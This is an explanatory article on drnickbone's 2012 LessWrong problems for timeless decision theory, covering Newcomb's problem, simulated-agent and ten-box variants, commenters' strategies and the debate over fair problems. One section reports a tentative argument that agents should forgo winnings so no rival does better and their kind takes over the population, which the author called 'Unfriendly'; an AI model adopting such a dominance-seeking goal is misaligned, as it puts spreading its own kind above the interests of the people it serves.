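# Drnickbone's problematic problems for timeless decision theory

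## Timeless decision theory and the two problems set against it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose among the acts open to it. Since 1969, much of the field has concerned cases where somebody can predict the choice in advance, and in the late 2000s contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, developed new theories with those cases in mind. Drnickbone is the pseudonym of a LessWrong user who was active mainly in 2012 and returned in 2026, after several years away, with *AI Co-operation and AI Alignment*. In May 2012 drnickbone published *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post with two decision problems in which an agent following timeless decision theory (TDT), one of the new theories, earns less than an agent following causal decision theory, the older theory that TDT's author designed it to beat. In both problems an agent's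 payoff depends only on which boxes it takes, so they appear as fair as the puzzle that TDT's supporters had been using against the causal theory.

### Newcomb's problem

That puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor, called Omega in most LessWrong versions, sets two boxes before an agent. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). Omega has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in B only if it predicted one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the boxes' contents. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, adds that the agent has watched a thousand earlier games and the predictor was right in every one.

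| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take A and B | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. The choice cannot affect the contents of box B, so a CDT agent assigns the same probability, p, to B being full whichever act it considers. One-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. If Omega predicted this correctly, as its record suggests it would, the agent finds B empty and leaves with $1,000.

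Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would be best to learn it had chosen. One-boxing is strong evidence that B is full, and two-boxing is strong evidence that B is empty. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the EDT agent one-boxes. If Omega is right with probability q, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q), so one-boxing is better even when Omega is only slightly more accurate than chance (q > 0.5005).

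Defenders of CDT know that two-boxers end up with less money in Newcomb's problem. Their answer, as crazy88 sets it out in *Decision Theory FAQ*, is to distinguish the winning decision from the winning type of agent. One-boxers do well because Omega took them for one-boxers and filled the box, so a two-boxer who envies them envies their options, not their choice. On this view, Omega pays people for being irrational. The same argument comes up in defence of TDT when TDT is the theory that earns less.

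EDT has a problem of its own. Suppose that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 10% of those who don't, but that a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, and gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die compared with 99% of non-chewers, and among everyone else, 8% compared with 11%. Because chewing is evidence of having the gene, an EDT agent, at least on the simplest reading of the theory, refuses gum even though it would help, while a CDT agent chews it.

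### Timeless decision theory and linked decisions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, wanted a decision theory under which an agent takes the million and also chews the gum. His August 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes the theory in one sentence: an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, wherever that computation runs, including inside simulations.

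The reasoning behind this starts with two pocket calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who has inspected both machines down to the last transistor, but has not done the multiplication, is still unsure what either will display. If they learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, they will conclude that the Venus calculator does too, before light could travel between the planets. This contradicts the standard reading of causal diagrams, under which any remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of any remaining uncertainty about the other once the full initial state of each machine is known.

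In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky makes the same point with bets, this time on a multiplication with two candidate answers, each 50% likely. A person might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the first calculator shows one answer, and another $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the second calculator shows the other answer. If the two displays were independent, a ticket that pays $100 only when both things happen would be worth $25. But both calculators are doing the same multiplication, so no sensible person would pay even ten cents for that ticket.

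Yudkowsky's repair is to add a node to the causal diagram for the unknown result of the computation, with an arrow to each display. He is careful to say that this is a way of representing ignorance and not a claim that sums float about in space pushing on machines. The agent's own decision then gets the same treatment. Where a CDT agent asks what would happen if its physical act were different and everything before the act stayed put, a TDT agent asks what would happen if the result of its decision computation were different. In symbols, it picks the act a that maximises

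Σ U(o) · P(if this computation yields a, then outcome o | the rest of the universe),

with the sum running over outcomes o. In Newcomb's problem Omega predicts by modelling the agent, and the model runs the same computation as the agent does. If that computation yields two-boxing, the model two-boxes and B is empty. If it yields one-boxing, B is full. The TDT agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes B alone. In the gum case there is no second copy of its reasoning whose output matters, so it thinks as a CDT agent would, and chews.

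Two decisions are *linked* when they must be the same because they are outputs of the same computation on the same input. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, which is a template ("multiply by X"), from a computation, which is an algorithm with everything filled in (678 × 987). A computation's output is fixed, but two agents running the same algorithm on different inputs may well act differently. Several later attempts to rescue TDT try to exploit this.

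The model only has to one-box if the agent does and two-box if the agent does; it doesn't have to be an exact copy. The agent doesn't have to be sure of this link either. Suppose it gives probability r to the prediction tracking its choice, and otherwise treats the prediction as independent of its choice. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000r in expectation and costs $1,000, so the agent breaks even when r is one in a thousand.

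Linked decisions also matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners who cannot communicate must each decide whether to confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves twenty-five. If both confess, they serve ten years each, and if neither does, they serve two years each. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the partner does, so CDT agents confess. A TDT agent that knows its partner is another TDT agent in the same position treats the two decisions as one and stays silent.

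Results like these gave TDT's supporters large ambitions for it. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, describes TDT as an algorithm that "consistently wins" where CDT and EDT fail. Yudkowsky made the more guarded claim that TDT succeeds on problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision an agent makes and not on the exact algorithm behind it. Drnickbone's problems appear to belong to that class.

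A close relative of TDT appeared at almost the same moment. The LessWrong contributor Wei Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, and the name updateless decision theory (UDT) came later. Dai also has the agent choose the output of its own program wherever that program runs. What UDT adds is that the agent does not first narrow its attention to the worlds that fit what it has seen. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes a version of the procedure in two steps. Before any input arrives, the agent scores every possible policy f, meaning every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, by

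EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the ways the world might go, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. Then, on receiving an input X, it looks up what the best policy prescribes for X and does that.

TDT and UDT differ in a case that LessWrong users call counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On one side it asks the agent for $100; on the other it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 when asked. A TDT agent who gets the request already knows how the coin fell, sees nothing to gain, and refuses. Dai gives the agent a starting balance of $100, so a policy of paying leaves it with nothing half the time and $10,100 the other half, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so a UDT agent pays. In Newcomb's problem the agent learns nothing comparable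 before choosing, and the two theories agree. Drnickbone aimed the new problems at TDT "and related theories".

### Problem 1: the simulated TDT agent

Omega presents the usual two boxes and tells the agent that, before the agent came in, Omega simulated an agent running TDT facing this same problem. Omega put $1 million in box B if the simulated agent one-boxed and left the box empty if it two-boxed. Box A holds $1,000 either way. Omega does not reveal what the simulated agent did.

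Write a for the choice of the agent in the room and s for the choice of the simulated agent. The payoff is

U(a, s) = 1,000,000 if s is one-boxing, plus 1,000 if a is two-boxing.

These are the same four numbers as in the Newcomb table, with the simulated agent's choice in place of Omega's prediction. The formula does not include the algorithm of the agent in the room. This differs from an openly discriminatory problem that drnickbone also presents, in which Omega checks whether the agent uses TDT and empties box B if it does.

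An agent that runs TDT is running the same computation that Omega simulated, on the same announcement, so a = s. Only two of the four outcomes are therefore possible: U(one, one) = $1,000,000 and U(two, two) = $1,000. The agent one-boxes and receives $1,000,000.

Any other agent can treat s as settled. The simulated agent reasoned as above and one-boxed, so box B is full. The other agent therefore chooses between U(one, one) = $1,000,000 and U(two, one) = $1,001,000, and takes both boxes. A CDT agent doesn't need to work out what the simulated agent did, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way. An EDT agent one-boxes in the original Newcomb's problem because its own choice is evidence about the prediction. Here it knows that Omega simulated a different agent, but it still needs to reconstruct the TDT agent's reasoning, after which its own choice gives no further evidence about box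 B.

The TDT agent can follow the same reasoning, which makes this uncomfortable. As drnickbone pointed out in the comments, Omega puts $1,001,000 in the room no matter who walks in. The TDT agent can work out that box B is full, but it still has to forgo the other $1,000. If it took both boxes because B is full, the simulated agent would have taken both for the same reason, and B would be empty.

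Some commenters doubted that the problem is well defined, since a simulation of it would seem to contain an Omega who has run another simulation of it, and so on. The regress is harmless because Omega needs only the simulated agent's choice, and that agent chooses without seeing inside its boxes, so nobody has to fill them. The LessWrong user cousin_it thought the problem was easy to write as a short program, with one function for the TDT agent and another for the agent in the room. cousin_it noted that the second function could just return 2, meaning "take both". An agent therefore doesn't need a sophisticated decision theory, or any decision theory, to beat TDT here.

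A related complaint was that Omega, supposedly always truthful, would be lying to the simulated agent by telling it that an earlier simulation had taken place. Drnickbone replied that Omega could begin with a disclaimer such as "You may be one of my simulations", which would not change the payoffs.

The TDT agent's loss of $1,000 is small compared with a million, but it depends on how much box A holds. Suppose box A holds k dollars. The TDT agent compares $1,000,000 with k, so as long as k is less than a million, it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while its rival gets $1,000,000 + k. The gap is largest when k is just below a million. At k = $999,999, the rival gets $1,999,999, almost twice the TDT agent's winnings. If k is more than a million, the gap disappears, because the simulated agent two-boxes, Omega leaves box B empty, and both agents get k dollars.

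### Problem 2: the least likely box

The other problem has ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10. One holds $1 million and the rest are empty. An agent that tries to take more than one box gets nothing. Omega announces that it ran many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem, found the box the agent was least likely to take, and put the money there. If several boxes tied, Omega chose the one with the lowest number.

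Suppose the TDT agent takes box i with probability p_i. The money is in whichever box has the smallest p_i, and the agent in the room runs the same computation as the simulated one, so its chance of winning is that smallest p_i. Since the ten probabilities add up to 1, the smallest is at most 10%, and it reaches 10% only if they are all equal. The best a TDT agent can do is therefore to pick a box uniformly at random, for an expected $100,000.

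All ten boxes then tie, so Omega puts the million in box 1. Any agent that is not running TDT can work this out, take box 1, and win for certain. With n boxes, the TDT agent's chance of winning falls to 1/n, while the other agent's stays at 100%. At a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's expected winnings are $1,000 and the other agent's are $1 million, which makes Problem 2 much more damaging than Problem 1 if it is valid.

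One reader asked why box 1 should be special, and whether the problem would disappear if Omega broke ties less predictably. It would disappear if Omega chose at random among the tied boxes, because the money would then be equally likely to be in any of them, and a rival who knew everything about TDT would also win only 10% of the time. Drnickbone replied that choosing the lowest number is somewhat arbitrary, but that some deterministic rule is essential. With such a rule, the money's location can be calculated, so any uncertainty about it is about mathematics rather than chance.

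The TDT agent can do the same calculation as anyone else, but acting on the answer would move the money. If it took box 1 for certain, boxes 2 to 10 would tie at zero and the money would be in box 2. If it only slightly favoured box 1, some other box's probability would fall below 10%, and the money would be there. Randomising is the usual defence against an opponent who can predict you, but another commenter observed that Omega's rule undermines it at the one point where the probabilities are exactly equal.

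This makes Problem 2 more delicate than Problem 1, because Omega has to recognise an exact tie. If Omega could only run the simulation many times and count the choices, the totals for the ten boxes would almost never be equal. Chance would then determine which box was chosen least, and the rival would lose its advantage. Drnickbone offered two ways round this. Omega might inspect the simulated agent's program, see where it calls for random bits, and prove that the probabilities are equal, though for some programs there may be no easy proof. Failing that, Omega could treat the boxes as tied if, say, a billion runs showed no statistically significant difference between them. A TDT agent might then do very slightly better than 10% by favouring box 1 too faintly for Omega to notice, but the rival would keep almost all of its advantage.

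### The six questions

Drnickbone did not offer the two problems as a refutation. The post closes with six questions, which come to this:

1. Have TDT or UDT theorists already discovered problems like these, and if so, is there a known solution?
2. Does the analysis hold up, or would a TDT or UDT agent, for some reason that is easy to miss, make another choice?
3. Would a TDT agent that expected to face such problems want to turn itself into a CDT agent? The whole idea of TDT was that its agents never need to modify themselves.
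4. Could it be that there is no single TDT algorithm, so that "I simulated a TDT agent" is ambiguous? Omega could remove the ambiguity by publishing the source code of both agents, but then each particular version of TDT would lose on the problem that matches it.
5. Are the problems really fair, and is there any sense in which they are unfair and Newcomb's problem is not? Omega does seem to be rewarding irrationality here, which is just what CDT theorists have always said about Newcomb.
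6. Are agents more likely to meet Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where TDT succeeds, than problems like these, where it fails?

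## Whether a TDT agent can do better

Drnickbone was not certain of the analysis, and commenters challenged it on several grounds. Some doubted that simulating "this problem" made sense. Others accepted the set-up and looked for a strategy that would let a TDT agent do as well as its rivals.

### Whether the simulation makes sense

The regress and the charge that Omega lies to the simulated agent both have simple answers, but an Omega that keeps its word to everyone must also pay the simulated agent. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* included those payments and found TDT ahead. In Problem 1, the real and simulated TDT agents get $1 million each, while the rival gets $1,001,000. In Problem 2, the commenter assumed at least ten trial runs. Ten trial runs and the real game give TDT eleven 10% chances at $1 million, worth $1.1 million on average, while the rival gets $1 million.

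This changes the problem more than it solves it. Omega can announce that the game involves simulated agents and pay only the agent in the room. If that agent cares only about real money, it still earns less than its rival. Making the simulated agent willing to play for the real agent's benefit doesn't help either. If it knew it was the simulation, it could one-box so that the real agent could safely two-box and collect $1,001,000. But both agents hear the same announcement, and neither knows which it is.

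A more basic complaint was that nobody had shown the set-up has a solution. The result of the simulation is part of the problem that Omega simulates, and a loop like that can sound sensible in English but have no consistent answer. cousin_it replied that formal models of UDT already existed in which the agent provably halts and one-boxes.

The simpler model is in cousin_it's *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world is a program that returns an amount of money, and the agent is a smaller program that the world calls. The agent can read the world's source code and its own. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent outputs *a*, the world outputs *u*", with a maximum proof length so that the search ends. It then outputs the *a* paired with the largest *u* it found. In Newcomb's problem there are short proofs that one-boxing gives $1,000,000 and that two-boxing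 gives $1,000, and neither requires examining the agent's code.

That maximum is also a weakness, since nothing in the problem determines it, and an agent without it can go wrong. Suppose the agent came across a proof that it would not one-box. A conditional with a false premise is true, so it could also prove that one-boxing would give it nothing. It might then two-box for that reason, which would make the original proof correct. In December 2011 cousin_it published *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which blocks this and whose basic idea cousin_it shares with Vladimir Nesov. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program will finish. Here it tells the agent whether a statement has a proof in some formal system S. The agent then follows three steps:

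1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find an amount u such that S proves "if the agent takes a, it gets u".
3. Take the action with the largest u.

Step 1 ensures that S, if it proves only true things, can never prove that the agent will avoid an action. Suppose S proved that one-boxing gives $42. S also proves that one-boxing gives $1,000,000, from the code of the world alone. S would then prove that the agent doesn't one-box, which it cannot do. So $1,000,000 and $1,000 are the only values the agent can find, and it one-boxes.

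Problem 1 has the same structure when the agent in the room runs the same program as the simulated agent. One call to the program determines whether box B is filled, and another chooses which boxes to take. If the agent in the room runs a different program, taking both boxes is best. That seems enough to answer the doubt about Problem 1, at least for UDT, though TDT itself had no comparable formal version in 2012. Problem 2 needs more than this, because the agents in both models output one definite action, and an agent that reliably picks one particular box out of ten will never find the money there.

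### Rewriting itself as CDT

If CDT agents earn more, a TDT agent that expects such a problem might want to become one. A commenter answered that this would backfire because the simulated agent would make the same change. Both would then two-box, and the real agent would get $1,000.

That is right if Omega's simulation starts from the agent as it was before the rewriting. But Omega says only that it simulated an agent running TDT. If it puts a TDT agent directly into the simulated room, with no chance to rewrite itself, that agent one-boxes regardless of what the real agent did to itself the week before. The real agent, now running CDT, two-boxes and collects $1,001,000. On this reading drnickbone's worry stands, because a TDT agent gains by modifying itself, which TDT was supposed to make unnecessary.

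TDT agents would be foolish to switch to CDT entirely, though. A CDT agent earns $999,000 less than a TDT agent in Newcomb's problem and only $1,000 more in Problem 1, so switching pays only for an agent that expects more than 999 encounters with Problem 1 for each encounter with Newcomb's. Problem 2 gives a stronger reason to switch, since the CDT agent's advantage there is $900,000. An agent would lose less by keeping TDT and adding one exception, "two-box if Omega simulated an unmodified TDT agent". But this creates a slightly different decision theory, and Omega could simulate an agent that uses it in a later problem.

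### Alice and Bob

On 25 May 2012 drnickbone published a follow-up, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, which describes several ways an agent might avoid the problems while still following TDT. In one, the agent looks for any evidence about which agent it is, two-boxes if it can prove that it is not the simulated agent, and otherwise one-boxes.

Omega could make this easy by showing the agent its own program and the simulated agent's. Each program must cover everything that might affect the choice, including the agent's beliefs and preferences, the theorems it has proved, and any limits on its time and memory. If the two programs differ anywhere, the agent in the room knows it is real.

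A commenter on the original post gave the clearest example. Alice and Bob are TDT programs whose source code is identical except for a comment giving each one's name. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. If Alice is choosing, she finds that her code exactly matches the simulated program's, so she one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. If Bob is choosing, he finds that his code differs. He can work out that the simulated Alice found an exact match and one-boxed, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. His choice doesn't put the $1,000,000 at risk, because the simulated Alice followed the same rule as he does, and under that rule she one-boxes.

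Drnickbone worried that if Bob can treat a stray comment as a reason to regard Alice's decision as separate from his, the two may also defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. TDT agents would then become CliqueBots, programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. LaVictoire (2014) describes the drawbacks of CliqueBots in games where programs read each other's source code before playing. Two CliqueBots can cooperate only if their makers coordinated beforehand, and a population of them would split into incompatible cliques that defect against one another. Giving each program a list of approved partners helps somewhat, but the makers still have to anticipate one another.

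The commenter thought that Alice and Bob could avoid this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each sees an opponent whose source code is identical to its own apart from a comment. Their situations are the same, so their decisions are linked and they cooperate. Another commenter found this suspicious, because Bob reads the same source code in both games but treats Alice as a copy of himself in only one of them. To this commenter, Bob seemed to be looking for an excuse whenever one would benefit him.

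But Bob can keep the same view of Alice's algorithm in both games. Their decisions are linked only if they run the same algorithm on the same input, so he also has to ask whether her input matches his. In Problem 1 he is looking at an Alice who is looking at another Alice, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma he is looking at an Alice who is looking at him. The algorithm is the same in both games, but the input is effectively the same only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The objector came to agree with this after a long exchange.

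All the agents share a strategy and differ only in how they execute it. Drnickbone found this "slightly more convincing" than hoping that cooperation would survive, but still wanted a formal analysis. In some problems, separating decisions this finely might help some TDT agents and hurt others, and it isn't obvious which strategy they should then share. This approach also doesn't help Alice, or any other program that faces the problem built around it.

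Other commenters suggested that the agent detect the simulation from its surroundings, for example by comparing star maps or the rate at which cosmic rays flip bits in its memory. This is little help against Omega, which by assumption can simulate almost anything and usually puts its subjects in a sealed room.

### When Omega hides whom it simulated

The Alice and Bob strategy depends on information that Omega doesn't have to give. Omega could say only that it drew the simulated agent at random from all possible TDT programs. No TDT agent can then prove that it wasn't the one simulated, so they all one-box, and a CDT agent again gets $1,000 more.

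One commenter thought that each individual TDT agent should two-box here, since Omega almost certainly simulated some other program. The trouble is that every TDT agent can reason the same way. Suppose a fraction f of them two-box, perhaps those whose source code has some arbitrary feature. Box B is then full with probability 1 − f, and the average TDT agent expects

1,000,000(1 − f) + 1,000f = 1,000,000 − 999,000f.

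The TDT agents' average payoff is highest when f, the fraction who defect, is zero, so even a small group of defectors loses the agents more on average than it gains them.

Drnickbone then removed the special mention of TDT. Omega now draws the simulated agent from a population with many kinds of agent. Let A be the amount in the box that is always filled, and B the amount Omega puts in the other box if the simulated agent one-boxed. Let p be the probability that Omega drew a TDT agent, and q the probability that it drew another kind of agent that one-boxes. Each TDT agent expects (p + q)B if TDT agents one-box, and qB + A if they two-box. One-boxing is therefore better whenever p is greater than A/B, which is one in a thousand with the usual amounts. If TDT agents one-box, an agent of another kind that two-boxes expects (p + q)B + A, which is A more than a TDT agent expects.

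In the simplest case, a fair coin decides whether Omega simulates a CDT agent or a TDT agent. The CDT agent two-boxes and the TDT agent one-boxes, so box B is full half the time. The expected winnings are $500,000 for a TDT agent and $501,000 for a CDT agent. Some figures in the comments are slightly off; for example, one commenter gave TDT $500,500, but a one-boxer never collects the $1,000 in box A. The table gives the expected winnings for every combination of choices.

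| | CDT agents one-box | CDT agents two-box |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agents one-box | $1,000,000 each | TDT $500,000, CDT $501,000 |
| TDT agents two-box | TDT $501,000, CDT $500,000 | $1,000 each |

Whatever the CDT agents do, TDT agents get $499,000 more by one-boxing. If they two-boxed like the CDT agents, they would get $1,000. CDT agents would also get $499,000 more if they all one-boxed. They get more than the TDT agents only because the TDT agents' one-boxing keeps box B full half the time. Omega treats the two theories alike here, which matters for the argument about fairness.

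CDT agents may not two-box in this version as reliably as the table suggests. One commenter argued that a CDT agent who suspects it may be inside the predictor can one-box for causal reasons, because its choice there determines what goes into the box. Most commenters assumed a CDT agent that doesn't reason this way.

cousin_it saw a resemblance to an older puzzle of Wei Dai's, known as 2TDT-1CDT, though drnickbone's problems are much simpler. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* includes a version of it in a list of open difficulties. A population consists mostly of TDT or UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify, and random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The TDT agents cooperate because their partner is probably like them. The CDT agents defect, and do better.

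### Favourite and unlucky numbers

A TDT agent has more scope to do better in Problem 2. The original analysis gave it at most a 10% chance of success, assuming that the simulated agent and the agent in the room choose each box with the same probabilities. Drnickbone's follow-up drops that assumption by giving each TDT agent a favourite number, 1 or 2, fixed by some balanced function of its source code, such as the first bit of a cryptographic hash. The agent always takes the box with that number.

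If the simulated agent's favourite is 1, the other nine boxes tie at zero probability of being chosen, and Omega puts the money in box 2. If its favourite is 2, the money goes in box 1. The agent in the room doesn't know which program Omega simulated, so it takes its own favourite and wins if the two favourites differ, which is half the time. A CDT agent knows only that the money is in box 1 or box 2, so it also wins half the time and no longer does better than the TDT agent.

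This depends on Omega simulating an agent whose favourite is already fixed. When a similar idea came up under the first post, a commenter pointed out that Omega might instead simulate a newly made TDT agent and watch it acquire its favourite. Over many runs, the agent would pick boxes 1 and 2 equally often and never pick the others, so Omega would put the money in box 3.

The strategy also fails if Omega reveals the simulated agent's code. How well a TDT agent can then do depends on what "this problem" means. Drnickbone took it to mean that the simulated agent is shown the same code, which is its own. On that reading, a TDT agent whose code matches the code it is shown should choose among the ten boxes at random, and one whose code differs should take box 1. The LessWrong user lackofcheese took it to mean that Omega picks a TDT agent at random and, when simulating it, shows it the code of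 another random TDT agent. On that reading, lackofcheese found a way to win about 55% of the time, and drnickbone then improved on it with "unlucky numbers".

Each agent has an unlucky number from 1 to 10, again fixed by its source code and evenly spread over all agents. The agent compares its own number with that of the agent whose code it sees, and chooses as follows, where ε is a very small positive number:

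- If the numbers differ, it takes the other agent's unlucky box with probability 1 − ε, never takes its own, and takes each of the remaining eight with probability ε/8.
- If the numbers are the same, it takes the shared unlucky box with probability 1/10 − ε, and each of the other nine with probability 1/10 + ε/9.

In both cases an agent takes its own unlucky box less often than any other. This is true of the simulated agent whatever code Omega showed it, so Omega always puts the money in the simulated agent's unlucky box. The agent in the room can work out which box that is. Suppose its own number is 3 and the simulated agent's is 7. The money is in box 7, and it takes box 7 almost every time. Only when the numbers coincide does it have to hold back, because taking the shared box more often would mean that the simulated agent might do so too, and the money would move. The numbers differ nine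 times in ten, so its chance of winning is

9/10 × (1 − ε) + 1/10 × (1/10 − ε) = 0.91 − ε.

The agent can do better still if Omega instead runs the simulated agent many times, displaying a new random program each time, and counts its choices over all the runs. The agent then always takes the other agent's unlucky box when the numbers differ, and takes the shared box with probability 1 − ε when they match. Over all the runs, it still takes its own unlucky box slightly less often than any other, and its chance of winning rises to 1 − ε/10.

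| What Omega simulates and reveals | TDT agent's chance | CDT agent's chance |
|---|---|---|
| One TDT agent, code hidden | 50% | 50% |
| One TDT agent, which sees its own code; the agent in the room is an exact match | 10% | 100% |
| The same, but the agent in the room differs | 100% | 100% |
| A random TDT agent, which sees one other random program | about 91% | 100% |
| The same, counted over many runs with new programs | almost 100% | 100% |
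| Many random TDT agents, choices pooled | 10% | 100% |

So small changes in the wording of Problem 2 remove most or all of the tenfold loss. But Omega can restore it by pooling the choices of many TDT agents, as in the last row, and putting the money in the box they are least likely to take as a group. Their best response is for each to choose at random, and any outsider takes box 1 and wins. In drnickbone's last variant, Omega doesn't mention TDT at all, and samples agents from its best projections of the future. If TDT is as good as its supporters hope, nearly all those future agents will use it, which lets a CDT agent in the present win.

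### Accepting a loss so that nobody earns more

The remaining option is for a TDT agent to make sure that no rival does better than it does. In Problem 1, it could two-box, knowing that the simulated agent would do the same. It and its CDT rival would then get $1,000 each, so the TDT agent would give up $999,000 to deprive its rival of $1 million. Drnickbone tentatively defended this on evolutionary grounds, arguing that if TDT agents at least match every rival at every opportunity, they may take over the population, which could be worth more to them than the money they lose. Drnickbone also thought that this sounded like "a rather Unfriendly form of AI".

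A commenter replied that the answer depends on what the agent wants. If holding back a rival is worth more than $999,000 to it, ordinary TDT reasoning already leads it to two-box. If not, it is right to take the million and let the rival have more. This seems correct, so the resolution never to be beaten is redundant in the first case and harmful in the second.

The resolution is harder to keep in Problem 2, because choosing at random doesn't stop a rival from finding box 1. Drnickbone suggested that TDT agents might choose one box very slightly less often than the others. A calculation would determine which box, but it would be so long that only Omega and the most powerful TDT agents could finish it. The less powerful TDT agents actually competing for the money would choose at random. A rival would see ten equal probabilities and go to box 1, where its chance of finding the money would drop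 to 10%, but the TDT agents' chance wouldn't rise.

A later proposal has a similar effect in Problem 1. *Identity and quining in UDT*, a LessWrong post of March 2015, calls this kind of case the "anti-Newcomb problem", attributes the difficulty to how a UDT agent works out which parts of the world its decision controls, and suggests replacement theories. In the comments, the post's author explained that one of them, XDT, gets $1,001,000 when Omega simulates a UDT agent, while UDT gets $1,000,000. When Omega simulates an XDT agent, XDT is not beaten, but only because box B is empty for everyone and nobody gets more than $1,000. Another commenter, Manfred, didn't see why XDT shouldn't get the million in that case, since 1,000,000 is bigger than 1,000.

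## Whether the problems are fair

No strategy closes the gap in every version of the two problems, but TDT's supporters can still argue that the problems shouldn't count. Any decision theory does badly if somebody rigs the payoffs against it. Drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives an example called Discrimination, in which Omega presents the usual two boxes but leaves box B empty if it detects that the agent runs TDT.

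| | Agent runs TDT | Agent runs anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take A and B | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In Discrimination, two agents can make the same choice and receive amounts that differ by $1 million. The TDT agent should take both boxes and get $1,000, and it would be odd to blame its decision theory for the missing $1 million. The commenters disagreed about whether Problems 1 and 2 are less obvious versions of Discrimination.

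### What "fair" means

Yudkowsky had limited his claims for TDT to problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision an agent makes, which excludes cases like Discrimination. One commenter on drnickbone's post paraphrased Yudkowsky's test as considering only what an agent does and what others predict it will do, not what the agent is. Drnickbone's version is that the reward must be a function of the agent's actual choices in the problem, regardless of how it made them or what it would choose in other problems.

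Arbital's *Fair problem class*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, requires that payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. For example, a problem is fair if it pays $10 to any agent that chooses X and nothing to any agent that chooses Y. It is unfair if it pays the $10 to an agent that chose X because X comes first in the alphabet, but nothing to one that chose X because it wanted the money.

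These definitions classify some problems differently. In counterfactual mugging, the $10,000 depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. This is a fact about the agent's policy, so the problem passes Arbital's test, but it seems to fail drnickbone's if "actual choices" is read strictly. Newcomb's problem also needs some allowance for predictions to count as fair, since two one-boxers can receive different amounts if Omega sometimes makes mistakes.

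Problem 1 needs no such allowance. The simulated TDT agent one-boxes no matter who is playing, so anyone who one-boxes gets $1,000,000 and anyone who two-boxes gets $1,001,000. Problem 1 is therefore fairer than Newcomb's problem by the strictest of these standards.

### Discrimination in disguise

A commenter who thought the problems unfair imagined Alphabetic Decision Theory, in which an agent writes a description of each option and picks the option whose description comes first alphabetically. It is a terrible theory, but Omega can make it win by giving $1,000 to any agent that uses it and torturing every other agent for a year.

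The commenter thought Problem 1 did the same thing less openly. Omega in effect tells TDT agents that they can't have the contents of both boxes, and fills both boxes for everyone else. As evidence, the commenter offered "TDT-prime", a copy of TDT that would two-box and win because some irrelevant difference stops Omega from recognising it.

The reply was that it matters whether TDT-prime can tell that it isn't the simulated agent, but not whether Omega can tell the two apart, because Omega never checks who is in the room. The problem therefore passes Yudkowsky's test, "yet it acts like an unfair test".

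Another commenter argued that the problems are unfair because the agents don't have the same information. Every agent except a TDT agent can be sure it is not the simulation. The TDT agent lacks this information because of what it is, not because of anything it decides. Its choice also counts twice, once in the simulation and once in the room, while its rival's counts only once. The commenter on the other side agreed that this was unfair, but said that Yudkowsky's definition fails to capture it.

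This asymmetry is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the CDT agent still earns $1,000 more in drnickbone's coin-flip version, where both kinds of agent have the same reason to wonder whether they are the simulation.

Commenters also tried to write a better definition of a fair problem. One proposal was to count a problem as unfair if Omega simulates a particular decision theory. But Omega could run a computation that amounts to simulating TDT without naming it, and there may be no general way to recognise such a computation. Under another proposal, a problem is fair if an agent that decides by tossing a coin, whose result Omega can foresee, always receives what a deliberating agent receives for the same choice. Its proposer soon withdrew it, because it fails when another player's choice depends on whether the agent is predicting that player, as can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

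### The same complaint about Newcomb's problem

CDT's defenders have long complained that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. *Decision theory and “winning”*, a draft section for the LessWrong FAQ, quotes the philosopher James Joyce's version of this complaint. In it, a two-boxer called Rachel explains that Omega knew which type of agent she was, so $1,000 was the most she could get. A TDT agent could say much the same after Problem 1, except that the most it could get was $1,000,000.

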